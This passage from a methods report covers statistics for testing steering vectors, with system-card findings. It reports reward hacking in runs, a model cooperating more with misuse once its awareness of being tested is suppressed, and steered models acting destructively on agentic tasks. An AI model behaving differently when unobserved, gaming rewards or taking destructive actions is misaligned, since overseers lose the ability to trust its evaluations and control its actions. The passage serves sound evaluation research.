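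Swapping the reasoning text, as in step 6, shows by which route a side effect arises but doesn't distinguish the three explanations.

### How many prompts are enough

If a steered model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Seeing none in 100 prompts is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 3%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is also just under 5%. In general, the upper limit after n prompts with no failures is about 3/n. Meek and colleagues saw no reward hacking in 60 runs with their strongest cap, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

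Small failure rates matter when there are many chances to fail. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent with a 1% chance of taking a destructive action at each of 100 steps. To show that fewer than 1% of long tasks go wrong, a developer needs about 300 such tasks without a failure. Three tasks totaling 300 steps would be much weaker evidence.

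Prompts that share content are not independent either. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 attacks came from only 100 harmful requests. If m prompts share each request and their outcomes have a correlation ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 2,500 attacks are worth about 430. Prompts that share a jailbreak are also related, which lowers the number further.

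Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one requires comparing their answers to each prompt, because the totals don't show how many answers changed. Suppose harmful answers rise from 4 to 10 in 100 requests. If six answers switched to harmful and none switched to harmless, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If ten switched to harmful and four to harmless, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 18% of the time.

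Testing more behaviours raises the risk of false alarms. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Testing each behaviour at 0.83%, one sixth of 5%, corrects for this but requires more random vectors. If none of B random vectors matches the real one, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 vectors can't give a p-value below 4.8%, and reaching 0.83% takes 119 vectors. Luo and colleagues first used 100 random vectors, which turned out to be too few for their stricter standard.

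### Errors by model judges

Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, honest or a refusal. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured rate is

s·p + f(1 − p)

If 1% of answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, the measured rate is 3.9%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. Missed cases also weaken a result of zero flags. With a perfect judge, zero flags in 300 prompts support an upper limit of 1% on the true rate. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, the same limit requires zero flags in 375 prompts.

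Steering can change the judge's error rate too. For example, a brevity vector might shorten the model's answers but leave 10% of them harmful, as before. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers when they are wordy but only 70% when they are terse, the measured rate falls from 9% to 7%, and the vector appears to make the model safer.

Luo and colleagues show how to detect an unreliable judge. Three people rated 1,368 answers and agreed almost completely, and the researchers compared a Gemma judge's ratings with theirs. The judge scored 0.562 on a scale where 1 is perfect, far below the 0.80 the researchers had required in advance, so they drew no firm conclusions from its ratings. Raj did not compare his judge with human ratings.

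An audit should have people label a sample from both conditions without knowing which is which. The sample should include answers that the judge called safe, so that people can find the cases it missed. Broken and unfinished answers need their own category. Raj removed 12 of his 288 comparisons because at least one answer never ended. All 12 came from Llama-3.1-8B, so leaving them out hides a side effect that mattered for that model.

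### Steering in laboratory system cards

Some system cards, the reports AI companies publish on how they tested a new model, now include steering experiments on models much larger than those in most academic studies. Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, called evaluation awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and misuse, while other evaluations showed limited effects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

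Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in general. If the second explanation is right, steering removed something the model needs to spot harmful requests, which is closer to a loss of competence than a change of values. The narrow pattern is weak evidence of broad value drift. There is no comparison with random vectors in the quoted passage, so we can't rule out general damage.

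Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports a result that bears more directly on reasoning. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the alignment assessment, vectors for calm, pleasant emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often in tasks where it acted on its own. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and careful, analytical personas made it deliberate more and act destructively less often.

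This suggests that shortening deliberation could make even a leading commercial model more reckless. But these vectors changed mood or persona along with deliberation, and any of these changes could have made the model behave differently. Forcing the steered and unsteered models to reason for the same length would help separate these effects. A vector built from terse maths solutions might also cut different parts of the reasoning than these vectors did.

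In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier model development, without telling users, through methods that included steering vectors. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Users of a product steered this way couldn't compare answers with and without the vector, so only the developer, or auditors with access to the model, could run the tests above.

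A laboratory could use existing tests to check for changed values. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already covers refusals, cooperation with misuse, honesty under pressure, preferences between tasks and conduct in long tasks. The laboratory could run the same tests with a reasoning vector switched on and off, and again with random vectors.
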